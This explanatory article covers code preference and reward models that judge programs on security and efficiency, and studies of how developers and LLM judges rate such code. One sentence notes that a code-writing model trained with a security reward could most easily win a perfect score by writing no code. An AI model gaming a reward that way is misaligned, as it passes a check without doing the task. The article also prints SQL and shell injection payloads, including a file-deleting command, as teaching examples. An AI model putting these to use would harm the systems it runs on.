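# Reward models and preference classifiers that judge code on security and efficiency

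## What a code preference model does

A code preference model is a machine-learning model that chooses between two computer programs. It takes an instruction (such as "write a function that finds a customer's orders"), two programs that each try to carry it out, and a criterion for comparing them. The criterion can be security, efficiency, or correctness, meaning whether the program does what the instruction asks. Such models add the most when judging security and efficiency, because the usual way of checking code, running it on a few test inputs, reveals little about either.

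The idea comes from chatbots. Their developers asked people to compare pairs of answers, trained a model to predict which answer people would prefer, and then used that model in place of the people. The leading code preference models follow this method only in part. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeFavor, the best-known open recipe. In CodeFavor, a large language model (LLM) writes the training pairs and decides which program in each pair is better, and people compare programs only to test the result. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) stays somewhat closer to human practice. The largest part of its code training data consists of changes that programmers made to real projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and that the projects accepted. These changes are only indirect evidence of what people prefer, because nobody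 was asked to choose between two programs. But several LLMs had to agree on the purpose of each change before it became a training pair, and many of the other pairs contain bugs that a model deliberately inserted.

### One instruction, two programs

Suppose the instruction is to write a Python function that returns the items with a given name that belong to a given user. Program A joins strings to build the database query:

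```python
def find_items(db, owner, name):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + owner
             + "' AND itemname = '" + name + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Program B uses a parameterised query, in which question marks hold the places of the values:

```python
def find_items(db, owner, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?"
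    return db.execute(query, (owner, name)).fetchall()
```

Program A copies the user's input directly into the database command, so a quotation mark in the input ends the value early and the database reads the rest as part of the command. A user who searches for `name' OR 'a'='a` adds a condition that is always true and gets back every row in the table, including other people's.

This is called SQL injection because the query is written in SQL. The search string comes from MITRE's *CWE-89*, a standard reference entry on the flaw. In Program B, the database receives the command and the values separately, so it treats the same string as a name, which matches nothing. Given these two programs and the criterion "the code should be secure", a code preference model should choose B.

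A flaw like the one in Program A is a weakness, and it becomes a vulnerability when an attacker can exploit it in a working product. The American non-profit MITRE maintains a public catalogue of weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and gives each type a number. SQL injection is CWE-89, and log injection, in which an attacker inserts line breaks into a log to forge entries, is CWE-117. Researchers often report results by CWE category because an overall score can hide changes, such as when a code-writing model stops making one mistake and starts making another.

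The instruction has to be part of the input even when security is the only criterion, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. Without the instruction, a model that checked only for vulnerabilities would prefer the empty program to both A and B.

### What tests and tools can settle

If the table holds five items, including two lamps that belong to Ana, a search for Ana's lamps returns the same two rows in both programs. They will agree on other names too, unless the tester happens to try one with an apostrophe, such as O'Reilly, which breaks Program A's query. Both programs pass ordinary tests, so those tests cannot rank them. *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) is named for the misplaced trust that passing such tests encourages.

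The problem goes well beyond textbook examples. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 380,800 programs written by 32 LLMs for both working behaviour and resistance to attack. In each of the seven model families, the newest models wrote secure, working code more often than the oldest, but no family closed the gap between how often its code worked and how often it was also secure. Catching such flaws by testing requires someone to write the attack into the test. The benchmark used in the study, CWEval, includes a security test like this for each of its 119 tasks, but most code has none.

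A static analyser needs no tests. It can detect known insecure patterns in source code, such as a query built by joining strings, without running the code. MITRE warns that an analyser may raise a false alarm because it fails to recognise that a program already checks its input properly, and may miss a flaw that runs through a custom function or an outside library. It can miss many flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a comparison on code from the assistant GitHub Copilot in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people inspecting the code by hand found it in 73.84%.

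An analyser can't help rank programs if it flags none of them. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes a score for generated programs that weights test results at 0.6 and the findings of Bandit, an analyser for Python, at 0.4. In the pilot evaluation, Bandit flagged none of the programs, so all of them received full marks for security, whether or not they were actually secure.

Efficiency is easier to define. It is measured by the time, memory or number of processor instructions that a working program needs to run. Liu and colleagues count processor instructions in their tests, while Paul and colleagues treat speed and memory as two separate criteria. Measurement matters because it can be hard to judge a program's efficiency by reading it. Python's built-in `str.count()` and a hand-written loop may both make a single pass through a string, but the built-in function is much faster because it runs as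 heavily optimised C code that doesn't appear in the program. However, Paul and colleagues point out that measured running times are noisy unless the code runs in a tightly controlled environment.

### Three ways of getting a preference

Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways of deciding which of two programs is better: run them, ask people, or ask a model.

Running the code gives the most reliable answer when it is possible, but the main limit is that much code will not run on demand. A fragment may be incomplete, or may need a graphics card or an exact version of some library, and these requirements are hard to work out from the text alone. Paul and colleagues add that self-contained programs, which are easy to execute, are rare in ordinary software, so a method that depends on execution covers an unrepresentative sample. Someone must also supply the tests. Developers can ask an LLM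 to write them, but a common way to vet those tests is to check whether generated programs and generated tests agree, which is circular and yields tests that are brittle or wrong. For a pair like A and B, execution can't show which is better unless the tests include an attack.

Having people label the training pairs costs too much. Liu and colleagues had three developers judge each pair, which took each developer 7.8 minutes on average. They estimated the cost at $6.10 a pair, assuming California's minimum wage. At that rate, labeling CodeFavor's 62,236 training pairs would take about 24,000 hours and cost about $380,000, and experienced programmers earn much more than the minimum wage. Human labels are also noisy because people differ in taste and expertise, and people often see no difference in security between a safe program and an unsafe one.

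The third way is to use an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to say which of two programs is better. It is far cheaper than a panel of developers and can assess code that nobody can execute, but its verdicts can be unreliable. According to Liu and colleagues, good verdicts often depend on the reasoning of expensive proprietary models, and LLM judges have biases, such as favouring text that they wrote themselves. Paul and colleagues likewise describe general-purpose models as poorly calibrated evaluators of code when they have no reference solution to compare it with. Mistaken verdicts are also hard to spot, because the explanations given for them are usually as fluent as those for correct ones.

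Static analysis does not fit neatly into this list, although Liu and colleagues themselves take the security labels in their test set from an analyser. When judging how far to trust a label, it is simplest to group analysers with test runs as tools. Every label then comes from a person, a tool or a model, and what an accuracy figure means depends on which of these supplied the labels. If an analyser supplied them, for instance, accuracy measures agreement with a tool that misses flaws.

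### Pairwise classifiers and scalar reward models

A code preference model learns from labels of one or more of these kinds and predicts the preference for new programs without running code or consulting anyone. It trains on preference pairs, each containing two programs for the same instruction, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. These models have two main designs.

A pairwise classifier takes the instruction, the criterion and both programs as input, and outputs "A" or "B". It can therefore use the lines where the programs differ, which are the only lines that matter in the database example. CodeFavor includes models of this design.

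A scalar reward model reads one program at a time and gives it a single score. To compare two programs, a user runs the model on each and picks the one with the higher score. The scores have no unit, so a score of 3.1 is meaningful only relative to the score of another program written for the same instruction. The Themis models work this way, and a short text in the prompt specifies which of five criteria to apply: correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security.

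The choice between a scalar model and a pairwise classifier matters most when there are more than two candidates. Scores can rank any number of programs. Pairwise answers may not produce a ranking, because a classifier can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no best program. Paul and colleagues list this inconsistency as a drawback of pairwise models. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. In one of their tests, the models had to rank 40 solutions to a programming problem, which takes 40 readings with a scalar model, whereas comparing every pair would take 780. Neither problem arises when choosing between two versions of one function.

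### What the predictions are for

Developers use the predictions in three ways with LLMs that write code. First, a preference model can label pairs of programs in bulk, as Liu and colleagues note, and developers can use the labels to filter the worse programs out of training data. Second, the preference model can pick the best of several candidates that the code-writing model produces. *SecCodePRM* (2026) reports experiments in which a reward model for security chooses among ten candidates. Third, the prediction can serve as a training reward, a score that the code-writing model learns to raise. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a model that detects vulnerabilities in this way. It adds a second reward that discourages large changes in the length of the code, since otherwise the code-writing model could most easily get a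 perfect security score by writing no code.

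## How well people judge secure and insecure code

Chatbot developers treat human judgement as the standard that a preference model should match. For code, this makes sense only if people can tell which program is better. Liu and colleagues tested whether they can with CodePrefBench, the benchmark they built to test CodeFavor. It includes 1,219 pairs of Python programs for which test runs, instruction counts or a static analyser had already identified the better program, so each human choice could be checked. The developers who judged the pairs did well on correctness and fairly well on efficiency. On security they scored 59.7%, while guessing would score about 50%. They seldom chose the insecure program, and the score is low because they saw no difference between the programs in most pairs.

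### The CodePrefBench study

Eighteen software developers took part. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided the panel's answer. Two-thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, and 95% had programmed for more than two years. 43% rated their Python skills as advanced, and the rest rated theirs as intermediate. Liu and colleagues describe them as generalists rather than security specialists.

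People took an average of 7.8 minutes per judgement, with correctness averaging 6.8 minutes and efficiency and security about 9. A few judgements took 26 minutes or more. At three judgements per pair, each pair required an average of 23.4 person-minutes.

The developers also rated their own confidence, and none of them reported low confidence on any criterion. They reported "very high" confidence in 31.8% of judgements on correctness, 19.2% on security and 11.3% on efficiency. Their notes suggest this was partly because they could check correctness by trying the program out, whereas judging security and efficiency required specialist knowledge. Their confidence was a poor guide to their results, since they were more confident about security than efficiency but scored 15 points lower on security.

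### What a score of 59.7% means

CodePrefBench awards one point for a correct choice, half a point for an undecided answer and none for a wrong choice. The panel called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure, which contributed 37 points of its 59.7% score. The remaining 22.7 points must come from correct choices, so the panel chose the insecure program in the other 3.4% of pairs. Of the 207 security pairs, the panel was therefore undecided on 153, right on 47 and wrong on 7.

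The same calculation works for the other two criteria, because Liu and colleagues print the contribution of undecided answers beside each score.

| Criterion | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Score | Right when the panel chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% | 78% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% | 87% |

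Developers readily said which program was faster, and they were wrong on a fifth of all pairs. They mostly declined to say which was more secure, but when they did choose, they were right 87% of the time, a higher rate than for efficiency.

The 87% figure probably doesn't carry over to the other 153 pairs, because the 54 pairs on which the panel chose were presumably easier. Under the majority rule, the panel's answer was "equally secure" even if one developer spotted a flaw that the other two missed. Some undecided answers may also be reasonable, because the reference labels come from a static analyser and the flaw may hardly matter in practice. That is unlikely to explain most of them, since the best LLM judges agreed with the analyser on nearly every pair.

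Liu and colleagues report that 40.3% of the security tasks went unsolved, but this figure counts half of the undecided pairs as solved. If all undecided pairs count as unsolved, the panel failed to identify the safer program in 77.3% of cases. Counting half as solved gives the accuracy to expect if the developers had guessed at random whenever they saw no difference. The resulting 59.7% is therefore a fair estimate of how accurate they would have been if the study had forced them to choose.

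### A pair that all three developers got wrong

One of the wrong answers was unanimous. The task was to run `ps`, a command that reports on running processes, for a process number held in the variable `pid`. Reduced to the lines that matter, the two programs look roughly like this:

```python
# Program A
output = os.popen("ps -p " + pid).read()

# Program B
result = subprocess.run(["ps", "-p", pid], capture_output=True, text=True)
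output = result.stdout
```

All three developers preferred the program that used `os.popen`. That function passes the whole string to the shell, the part of the system that interprets typed commands, and the shell treats some characters as instructions. If a user supplies `$(rm -rf *)` as the process number, the shell first runs the command inside the parentheses, which deletes the files in the current folder. In Program B, `subprocess.run` starts `ps` without a shell and passes it the same text as an ordinary argument, so `ps` receives an invalid process number.

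The flaw resembles SQL injection, because Program A again mixes a user's data into a command. But here the reader has to know how two library functions behave, which the code doesn't show. Program B's safety also depends on how it calls `subprocess.run`. With `shell=True` and a single string, the function would use the shell too, and Program B would be no safer than Program A.

Other mistakes came from careless reading rather than missing knowledge. In one of the correctness pairs, the task was to count certain lower-case letters, and all three developers overlooked the word "lower-case". Telling people to look harder would prevent only this kind of mistake, so it matters which kind lies behind the 153 undecided security pairs.

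### Not looking and not knowing

Experiments on code review help separate the two. In a code review, a developer reads a colleague's change before it becomes part of the project. In one respect this is harder than comparing two programs, because the reviewer has no second version to show which lines matter.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Of the participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant received one of two versions at random. One built a database query by joining strings, as in the SQL injection example above. The other accepted a quantity from the user without checking its range, so a negative number gave the user an undeserved benefit. Both flaws were visible in the change, and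 the same kind of input check would have prevented either. The researchers also planted an ordinary bug to find out whether people who missed the vulnerability were paying attention.

Participants first reviewed the code without any mention of security. The researchers then told them that it contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Participants found SQL injection much more easily than the unchecked quantity, which is consistent with the idea that developers recognise attacks they have met in textbooks but struggle when they must work one out. The warning helped a significant share of those who had missed the flaw the first time, who evidently had the knowledge but hadn't applied it. Even with the warning, 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw.

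A follow-up tested whether a simple instruction could replace the warning. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, divided 150 participants into four groups to review code with two planted vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a cryptographic algorithm that is no longer safe. The first group received no special instructions. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third also received a general security checklist, and the fourth instead received a shorter checklist tailored to the planted vulnerabilities. Asking participants to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities. Neither checklist significantly improved detection further, which is surprising for the tailored one.

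Writing code follows a similar pattern. Braz and colleagues cite experiments in which 40 computer science students had to store passwords. None of the students whose instructions didn't mention security stored them safely, while twelve of those asked for a secure solution achieved at least some protection. Security seldom comes up without such a request. The 2021 paper by Braz and colleagues cites an analysis of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

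Inattention is therefore a good explanation for many missed vulnerabilities, but it does not explain the CodePrefBench result well. Those developers were marking pairs as "equally secure", so they knew they were judging security, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair with both versions side by side. Lack of knowledge seems a more likely cause, as Liu and colleagues also suggest. People who know what to look for can do much better, as the manual inspectors did in the comparison on Copilot's code that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite. A natural next experiment would be to give security specialists the 207 CodePrefBench pairs and count how many of the 153 undecided answers become correct.

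### Large collections of human votes

If asking about security has such a large effect, the instructions given to annotators matter as much as the number of annotators. The largest human-labelled collections of code preferences have many annotators, but their instructions don't ask about security.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from NVIDIA with 40,476 comparisons between pairs of LLM responses, of which 8,857 involve code in 14 programming languages. Between three and five people judged each pair, and those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering. They chose on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither response valid. They could search the web but could not use an LLM. Every label therefore comes from people, unlike the labels in CodeFavor's training data.

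For code, the annotators were also told to check whether the program had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed established coding styles. Neither those instructions nor the published guidelines mention code security. The guidelines rank the criteria for a preference in this order: overall helpfulness, correctness, clarity, length and complexity of language. An annotator who noticed a vulnerability could count it under helpfulness, but was not asked to look for one.

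The rule for ties is more worrying because it can favor unsafe code. The scale has no middle option, and under the guidelines, annotators who consider two responses equal must slightly prefer the shorter one. Safe code is often longer, because it checks its input or, as with `subprocess.run` above, passes arguments separately. An annotator who sees no difference in security between two otherwise equal programs would then follow the rule and choose the unsafe one if it is shorter. How often this happened is unknown, but the CodePrefBench panel saw no difference in nearly three-quarters of its security pairs, even when asked to judge security.

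Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between annotators. On the code pairs, weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.897, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because they kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. Developers disagree more when the data is filtered less. Liu and colleagues asked three developers which of two programs they would rather use, on one pair for each of 309 tasks, and only 145 pairs had no conflicting answers. Even high agreement is weak evidence about security if all the annotators overlook the same flaw.

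Still, reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on the dataset scored about ten percentage points higher than earlier models on two general benchmarks. The labels clearly contain a lot of information about which response people find more helpful.

### Votes after running the code

People might judge code better if they could see it work, which is the idea behind BigCodeArena, a public website that Zhuo, Jin and colleagues ran for five months (*BIGCODEARENA*, 2025). A visitor typed a request, two anonymous LLMs each wrote a program, and the site ran both. The visitor could then click through the web pages or games, edit the code and vote. The site showed both results at the same time so that visitors wouldn't favour a model for responding faster. It collected about 14,000 conversations. After removing those with only one turn or no executed code, Zhuo and colleagues had 4,731 votes.

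To check the quality of the votes, two experienced programmers judged 470 of the conversations again without seeing the original votes. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. So people who run the code before voting are fairly consistent, and many of the disagreements arose when both programs worked but handled input or errors differently.

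The BigCodeReward benchmark uses these votes to test whether models can predict if the visitor preferred the first program, the second or neither. The 15 models tested were general-purpose LLMs working as judges, though Zhuo and colleagues call them reward models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best without seeing what the programs did, agreeing with 59.7% of the votes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 66.2% when given the logs and screenshots from running the code. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%, so these figures are not comparable with those from two-way tests. Thirteen of the 15 models improved when they saw the logs and screenshots. The other two got much worse, and one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, apparently because it could not use the extra material well.

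Seeing a program run helps people judge its visible behavior, but it would not help them with the two searches for Ana's lamps, because they could use both all day without noticing that one is open to attack. On BigCodeArena, 72% of the 5,557 recorded sessions in which visitors interacted with a running program lasted 30 seconds or less. The site offered optional ratings for correctness, efficiency, ease of explanation, maintainability and interface design, but none for security. Web design and games made up about half of the requests, and it is natural to vote on those by how the result looks and behaves.

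### What developers reward when they choose

Developers also reveal their preferences through everyday choices, such as accepting one suggested completion over another. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) examines such choices to find what people reward and whether automated judges reward the same things. Its method, TRACE, covers three settings with about 500 human choices in each: completing code inside an editor, editing existing code on request, and answering programming questions in a chat. The paper compares these choices with the answers of 13 automated judges: seven general LLMs, four models trained specifically to judge, and two reward models.

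TRACE first builds a list of criteria on which responses differ. One LLM compares pairs of responses and describes the differences, engineers explain their preferences for a sample of pairs, and an LLM merges both sets of observations into ten criteria for each setting. Another LLM then scores every pair on each criterion, giving −1 if the first response is better, 1 if the second is better and 0 if they are equal.

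The last step is to estimate how much each criterion counts. Mittal and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for two-way choices, which here has the form

log(odds of choosing the second response) = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

with a constant term if needed. Each s is the score on one criterion and each β is the weight that the criterion carries. They fit one set of weights to the human choices and another to the choices of each judge, then subtract. In code completion, for example, GPT-5's weight for functional and logical alignment, meaning how well the code does what it should, exceeded the human weight by 0.574. Doing better on that criterion therefore raised a response's odds by an extra factor of about 1.8 with GPT-5, compared with its effect on the human choice.

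Across all the judges, eight of the 30 criteria showed a significant difference. In code completion, the judges gave too much weight to function and too little to clarity. In chat, they favoured long explanations, while the people who asked the questions preferred shorter ones specific to their problem. The weights describe associations and do not prove that a criterion caused a choice, but they are more useful than a single accuracy figure.

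According to Mittal and colleagues, even the best judges agreed with people only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance: 68.1% for completion, 56.1% for edits and 67.4% for chat. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time. The figures are generous because they exclude every pair on which the judge picked a different response the second time, including those where it merely favoured whichever response came first.

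On plain accuracy, which does not discard these cases, the best figures were 60.8%, 47.0% and 57.6%. Much of the drop comes from position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. In chat, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 66.8% on the generous measure to 27.8% on the plain one. Models trained specifically to judge were no less vulnerable, and some lost more than 40 points. The two reward models had no such gap because they scored each response separately, but the better of them still reached only 47.0% on edits. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

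People agreed with one another more often than the judges agreed with them, but the evidence is thin. The majority of a group of annotators matched the original user's choice in 83.3% of completions, 66.7% of edits and 70.0% of chats, with only 30 examples per setting. For edits, that is 20 out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 81%. Mittal and colleagues report that humans led the best judge by 22.5, 15.9 and 12.4 points respectively, although their own figures for edits give a lead of 19.7. These leads are based on plain accuracy. With the judges' more generous scores, they shrink to about 15, 11 and 3 points, and 30 examples are too few to establish a 3-point lead.

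Security is not among the 30 criteria. The closest is "explanatory and ethical awareness", which the paper illustrates with a program that hides personal data before logging it. The absence of a security criterion weakly suggests that developers choose code mostly for other reasons, but both the engineers and the LLM worked from small samples. In an editing example that opens the paper, the user prefers the response with more comments and fewer safeguards against errors, while the LLM judge prefers the more robust code.

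### What a model can learn from these votes

If a model were trained on security votes like those in CodePrefBench, the 207 pairs would yield only 54 usable labels, because an undecided answer gives no preference to train on. At about nine minutes per judgement and three judgements per pair, each usable label would take an hour and three-quarters of developers' time, or about $27 at the wage that Liu and colleagues assumed. Seven of the 54 labels (13%) would be wrong. A model can usually learn despite that error rate if the errors are random, because the correct labels outweigh them. But all three developers made the `os.popen` error, and if other generalists share the same gap in knowledge, collecting more votes would only make the wrong label look more certain.

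Missing labels are a bigger problem. A static analyser had flagged a weakness in each of the 153 pairs that people left undecided. The remaining votes would mostly cover flaws that developers already recognise, which the code review experiments suggest are the ones with a familiar attack, such as SQL injection. A model trained on those votes would get few examples of the flaws that people most need help with.

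Forcing the developers to choose would fill the gaps with poor labels. If they chose at random, four labels in ten would be wrong. They might also choose based on visible differences such as length or comments, and a model would then learn to treat short or well-commented programs as more secure. Votes on which program is better overall, like those in HelpSteer3-Preference and BigCodeArena, carry an even weaker signal about security, because nobody asked the voters about it.

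Human votes are more useful for judging whether a program works correctly. When the CodePrefBench panel chose between a correct program and a faulty one, it was right 93% of the time, and it scored higher on correctness overall than every model in the comparison. These judgments are useful even in a dataset about security, because a static analyser can confirm that a rewritten program no longer contains a known insecure pattern, but not that the program still works.

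## How the training pairs are made

Generalist developers are slow to label code for security, and most of their answers are undecided. Researchers who train code preference models therefore pair the old and new versions of a program that a programmer or a model has revised, since the new version is usually better. Liu and colleagues build all of CodeFavor's training data this way, as do Paul and colleagues for the largest part of theirs.

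The order of the versions isn't enough to make a preference pair, because programmers change code for many reasons and some changes make it worse. In both projects, LLMs make most of the decisions about whether the new version is better and on which criterion.

### Commit-Instruct

A commit is a saved change to a project's code, with a short message from the programmer describing it. CodeFavor's Commit-Instruct method turns commits into preference pairs with a single critic model, the open LLM Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The critic takes the message, the old code and the new code as input.

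In one of the paper's examples, a program chooses how to convert a file to PDF. The old code identified file types by strings such as `'image/jpeg'`. The programmer replaced these with constants such as `FileFormats.JPEG`, which live in a separate file. The critic handled the commit in three steps:

1. It explained the change, noting that constants prevent typing errors and make it easier to add or remove formats.
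2. It answered yes or no to the question of whether the change clearly improves the code. Here it answered yes, and named maintainability and readability as the gains.
3. It wrote a new training example based on the commit, with an instruction, a criterion, a weaker program, an improved program and a short explanation of the difference.

The instruction was to write a function that finds the conversion method for a file format. The criterion was that the code should be maintainable and readable, with the formats defined in one place. In shortened form, the pair looks like this:

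```python
# Rejected
def get_conversion(source_format):
    converters = {'application/pdf': conversions.NoOp,
                  'image/jpeg': conversions.JpegToPdf}
    return converters[source_format]

# Chosen
from .file_formats import FileFormats
def get_conversion(source_format):
    converters = {FileFormats.PDF: conversions.NoOp,
                  FileFormats.JPEG: conversions.JpegToPdf}
    return converters[source_format]
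```

The programmer supplied the idea and the direction of the change. The critic decided that it was an improvement, chose the criterion and wrote both programs. The programmer's original code called the converter it had found, but the critic's versions return the converter without calling it. Liu and colleagues had asked for self-contained code, but neither version imports the `conversions` module that both rely on, so neither would run on its own. These faults don't affect the label, because both programs share them and the criterion is readability. They would matter in a pair about correctness, and no step of the method runs the code.

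The critic's rejections affect the training data as much as its approvals. In another commit, a programmer had put an import inside a `try` block so that a notebook tool could start without an optional package. The critic classified the change as minor, so the commit produced no pair, even though the programmer had thought it worth making. The critic's explanation was also wrong for Python 3. It described the program storing the error text and continuing if the package was missing, but the code reads that text from `e.message`, which no longer exists, so the program would stop with a different error.

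Liu and colleagues started with 22,469 openly licensed Python commits from the EditPackFT-Multi collection. The critic accepted 91.9% of them, which gave 20,641 pairs. Either the collection contained few trivial changes or the critic was lenient. A human check of a few hundred accepted commits would help show which is true, but the paper does not report one.

### Critic-Evol

CodeFavor's other method, Critic-Evol, makes pairs without using commits. Llama-3-8B-Instruct drafts a program for each of 50,661 instructions from a public dataset. Liu and colleagues used a small model because they wanted one that was competent but weak enough to leave room for improvement. Llama-3-70B-Instruct then reviews each draft. If it finds nothing important to improve, the draft is discarded. Otherwise, it names a criterion and writes a better version, which becomes the chosen program, and the draft becomes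 the rejected one.

One of the instructions asks for a function that counts how often each word occurs in a text. The critic wrote that the draft was correct but could be more concise and efficient, and it made those two qualities the criterion. The two programs do the following:

```python
# Rejected: the draft
counts = {}
for word in text.split():
    word = word.lower()
    counts[word] = counts.get(word, 0) + 1
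return counts

# Chosen: the revision
return dict(Counter(text.lower().split()))
```

The draft was incorrect, and so was the revision that a model will learn to prefer. The instruction includes a sample sentence that ends in "dog.", and the expected result lists the word as `dog`. Both programs split the text only at spaces, so they list it as `dog.`, with the full stop attached.

The label is still defensible because the revision is shorter and probably faster on long texts, since `Counter` counts in compiled C code. But the critic overlooked a bug that a single test run would have exposed, so a pair that could have taught something about correctness covers only style and speed. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a critic can write a fluent review and still make a plain mistake, which then enters the data unchecked.

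The critic's instructions may also have reduced the number of security pairs in CodeFavor. Liu and colleagues gave the critic five worked examples and told it to concentrate on one significant weakness in correctness, efficiency, security or conciseness. They also told it not to worry about "trivial pitfalls", such as missing input validation. But missing validation is often the entire security flaw, as with the unchecked quantity in the code review experiments. The critic could still report such a flaw if it seemed significant, but the instruction probably led it to leave some out.

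The critic revised 82.1% of the drafts, which gave 41,595 pairs. Liu and colleagues removed the comments from these programs, because an LLM's comments can make faulty code seem correct. The preference in a Critic-Evol pair is only Llama-3-70B's opinion, whereas in a Commit-Instruct pair a programmer preferred the new version.

### What each source teaches

To compare the two sources, Liu and colleagues trained four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the resulting pairwise classifiers on CodePrefBench, with the commit-trained model first and the critique-trained one second.

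| Base model | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 54.5 / 59.8 | 79.3 / 70.5 | 96.1 / 95.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.3 / 55.5 | 71.9 / 74.7 | 82.1 / 86.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4 / 58.3 | 71.0 / 71.3 | 93.7 / 90.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.5 / 64.1 | 69.3 / 64.8 | 83.1 / 94.7 |

Models learned to judge correctness better from critiques in every case, by 3.2 to 8.6 points. The gap was larger, at 6.1 to 9.7 points, when Liu and colleagues trained the same four models to write an explanation before answering. When trained on commits alone, the models that wrote explanations scored between 48.0% and 51.8% on correctness, which is no better than guessing and slightly lower than each had scored before training.

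This makes sense if the small draft model writes many buggy programs and the critic catches a good share of them, while ordinary commits more often tidy or extend code that already works. But there are twice as many critique pairs as commit pairs, and Liu and colleagues observe that scores tend to rise with more training data. Training on equal numbers of each would separate the two explanations.

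For efficiency, commits were ahead by 8.8 points with Mistral Nemo and 4.5 with Mistral 7B, but behind by 2.8 and 0.3 with the other two base models. Among the explaining models, commits were also ahead in two cases and behind in two. So commits can teach efficiency better, as Liu and colleagues say, but not with every base model. The two wins are still notable because the commit dataset is half the size.

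Neither source is consistently better for security. Across the eight comparisons, each source scored higher in three, and they tied in two. Some of the differences are tiny, since one pair out of 207 is worth about half a point. CodeFavor's default models use both sources.

### How Themis mines commits

Paul and colleagues also ask LLMs to judge commits, but keep the code as programmers wrote it. They begin with openly licensed GitHub commits that change a single file, and exclude those with uninformative messages such as "wip" (work in progress) or "yolo". According to the team's description of the raw data, *Themis-Git-Commits*, each project also needed at least 15 stars (users' bookmarks), five contributors and ten reported issues.

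Paul and colleagues then sorted the commits by criterion. They used LLMs to generate search terms for each of the five criteria, such as "speed up" and "memoize" for running time. They trained a small classifier for each criterion on the matching commits, then used the classifiers to find more. This step may miss some security fixes, because programmers sometimes describe them vaguely to avoid alerting attackers.

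Several LLMs then rate each change from 1 to 5. A change gets a high rating only if it clearly improves the code on the criterion and contains few unrelated edits. The LLMs see both versions of the file and the commit message, with a warning that the message may not describe the change accurately. Paul and colleagues keep only changes on which the LLMs agree, and drop those with several purposes or no clear one.

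Finally, an LLM writes an instruction for each remaining pair, in a style such as a course assignment, a search query or a question on the programming site Stack Overflow. The instruction must be equally likely to lead an experienced developer to write either program. Otherwise, it can favor the insecure one. When Liu and colleagues built CodePrefBench, one of the original instructions asked for a SHA-1 hash, an outdated and less secure way of computing a digital fingerprint. An LLM judge preferred the insecure program because it did what the instruction said.

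The table shows who makes each decision in the three methods.

| Decision | Commit-Instruct | Critic-Evol | Themis commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the programs? | Llama-3-70B, following a programmer's change | Llama-3-8B drafts and Llama-3-70B revises | Programmers |
| Who writes the instruction? | Llama-3-70B | Makers of an existing dataset | An LLM |
| Who picks the criterion? | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B | Classifiers, then several LLMs |
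| Who says which program is better? | A programmer, if Llama-3-70B agrees | Llama-3-70B | A programmer, if the project and several LLMs agree |

On GitHub, a programmer proposes changes in a pull request, and the project accepts them by merging it. Paul and colleagues use only commits from merged pull requests that nobody later reverted, both for training and for their benchmark. Their data therefore has a human check that CodeFavor lacks. The check shows that the project wanted the change, though not that anyone examined its effect on security.

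The training commits date from before March 2019, and the benchmark commits from June 2019 to January 2021. The benchmark commits also come from different projects, so a model can't score well by remembering a project it has seen. Both periods end before LLM coding tools became common, which is why *Themis-Git-Commits* describes the changes as genuine human preferences.

Paul and colleagues clean the training data by removing very long examples, trivial code, non-English instructions and near-duplicates. They also remove any example whose instruction shares 13 consecutive words with an instruction in their own benchmark or in four other test sets.

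### The other pairs in Themis

The full dataset, Themis-CodePreference, contains more than 350,000 pairs in eight programming languages: C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Commits supply 126,586 of the pairs. The rest come from very different sources, and the meaning of "chosen" varies slightly from source to source.

More than a fifth of the dataset, 77,153 pairs, comes from a collection for training code search models. In each pair, the chosen program is the correct search result and the rejected one is a similar-looking wrong one. A model trained on these pairs learns to recognise whether a program answers the instruction, which is useful but easier than telling a good answer from a slightly better one.

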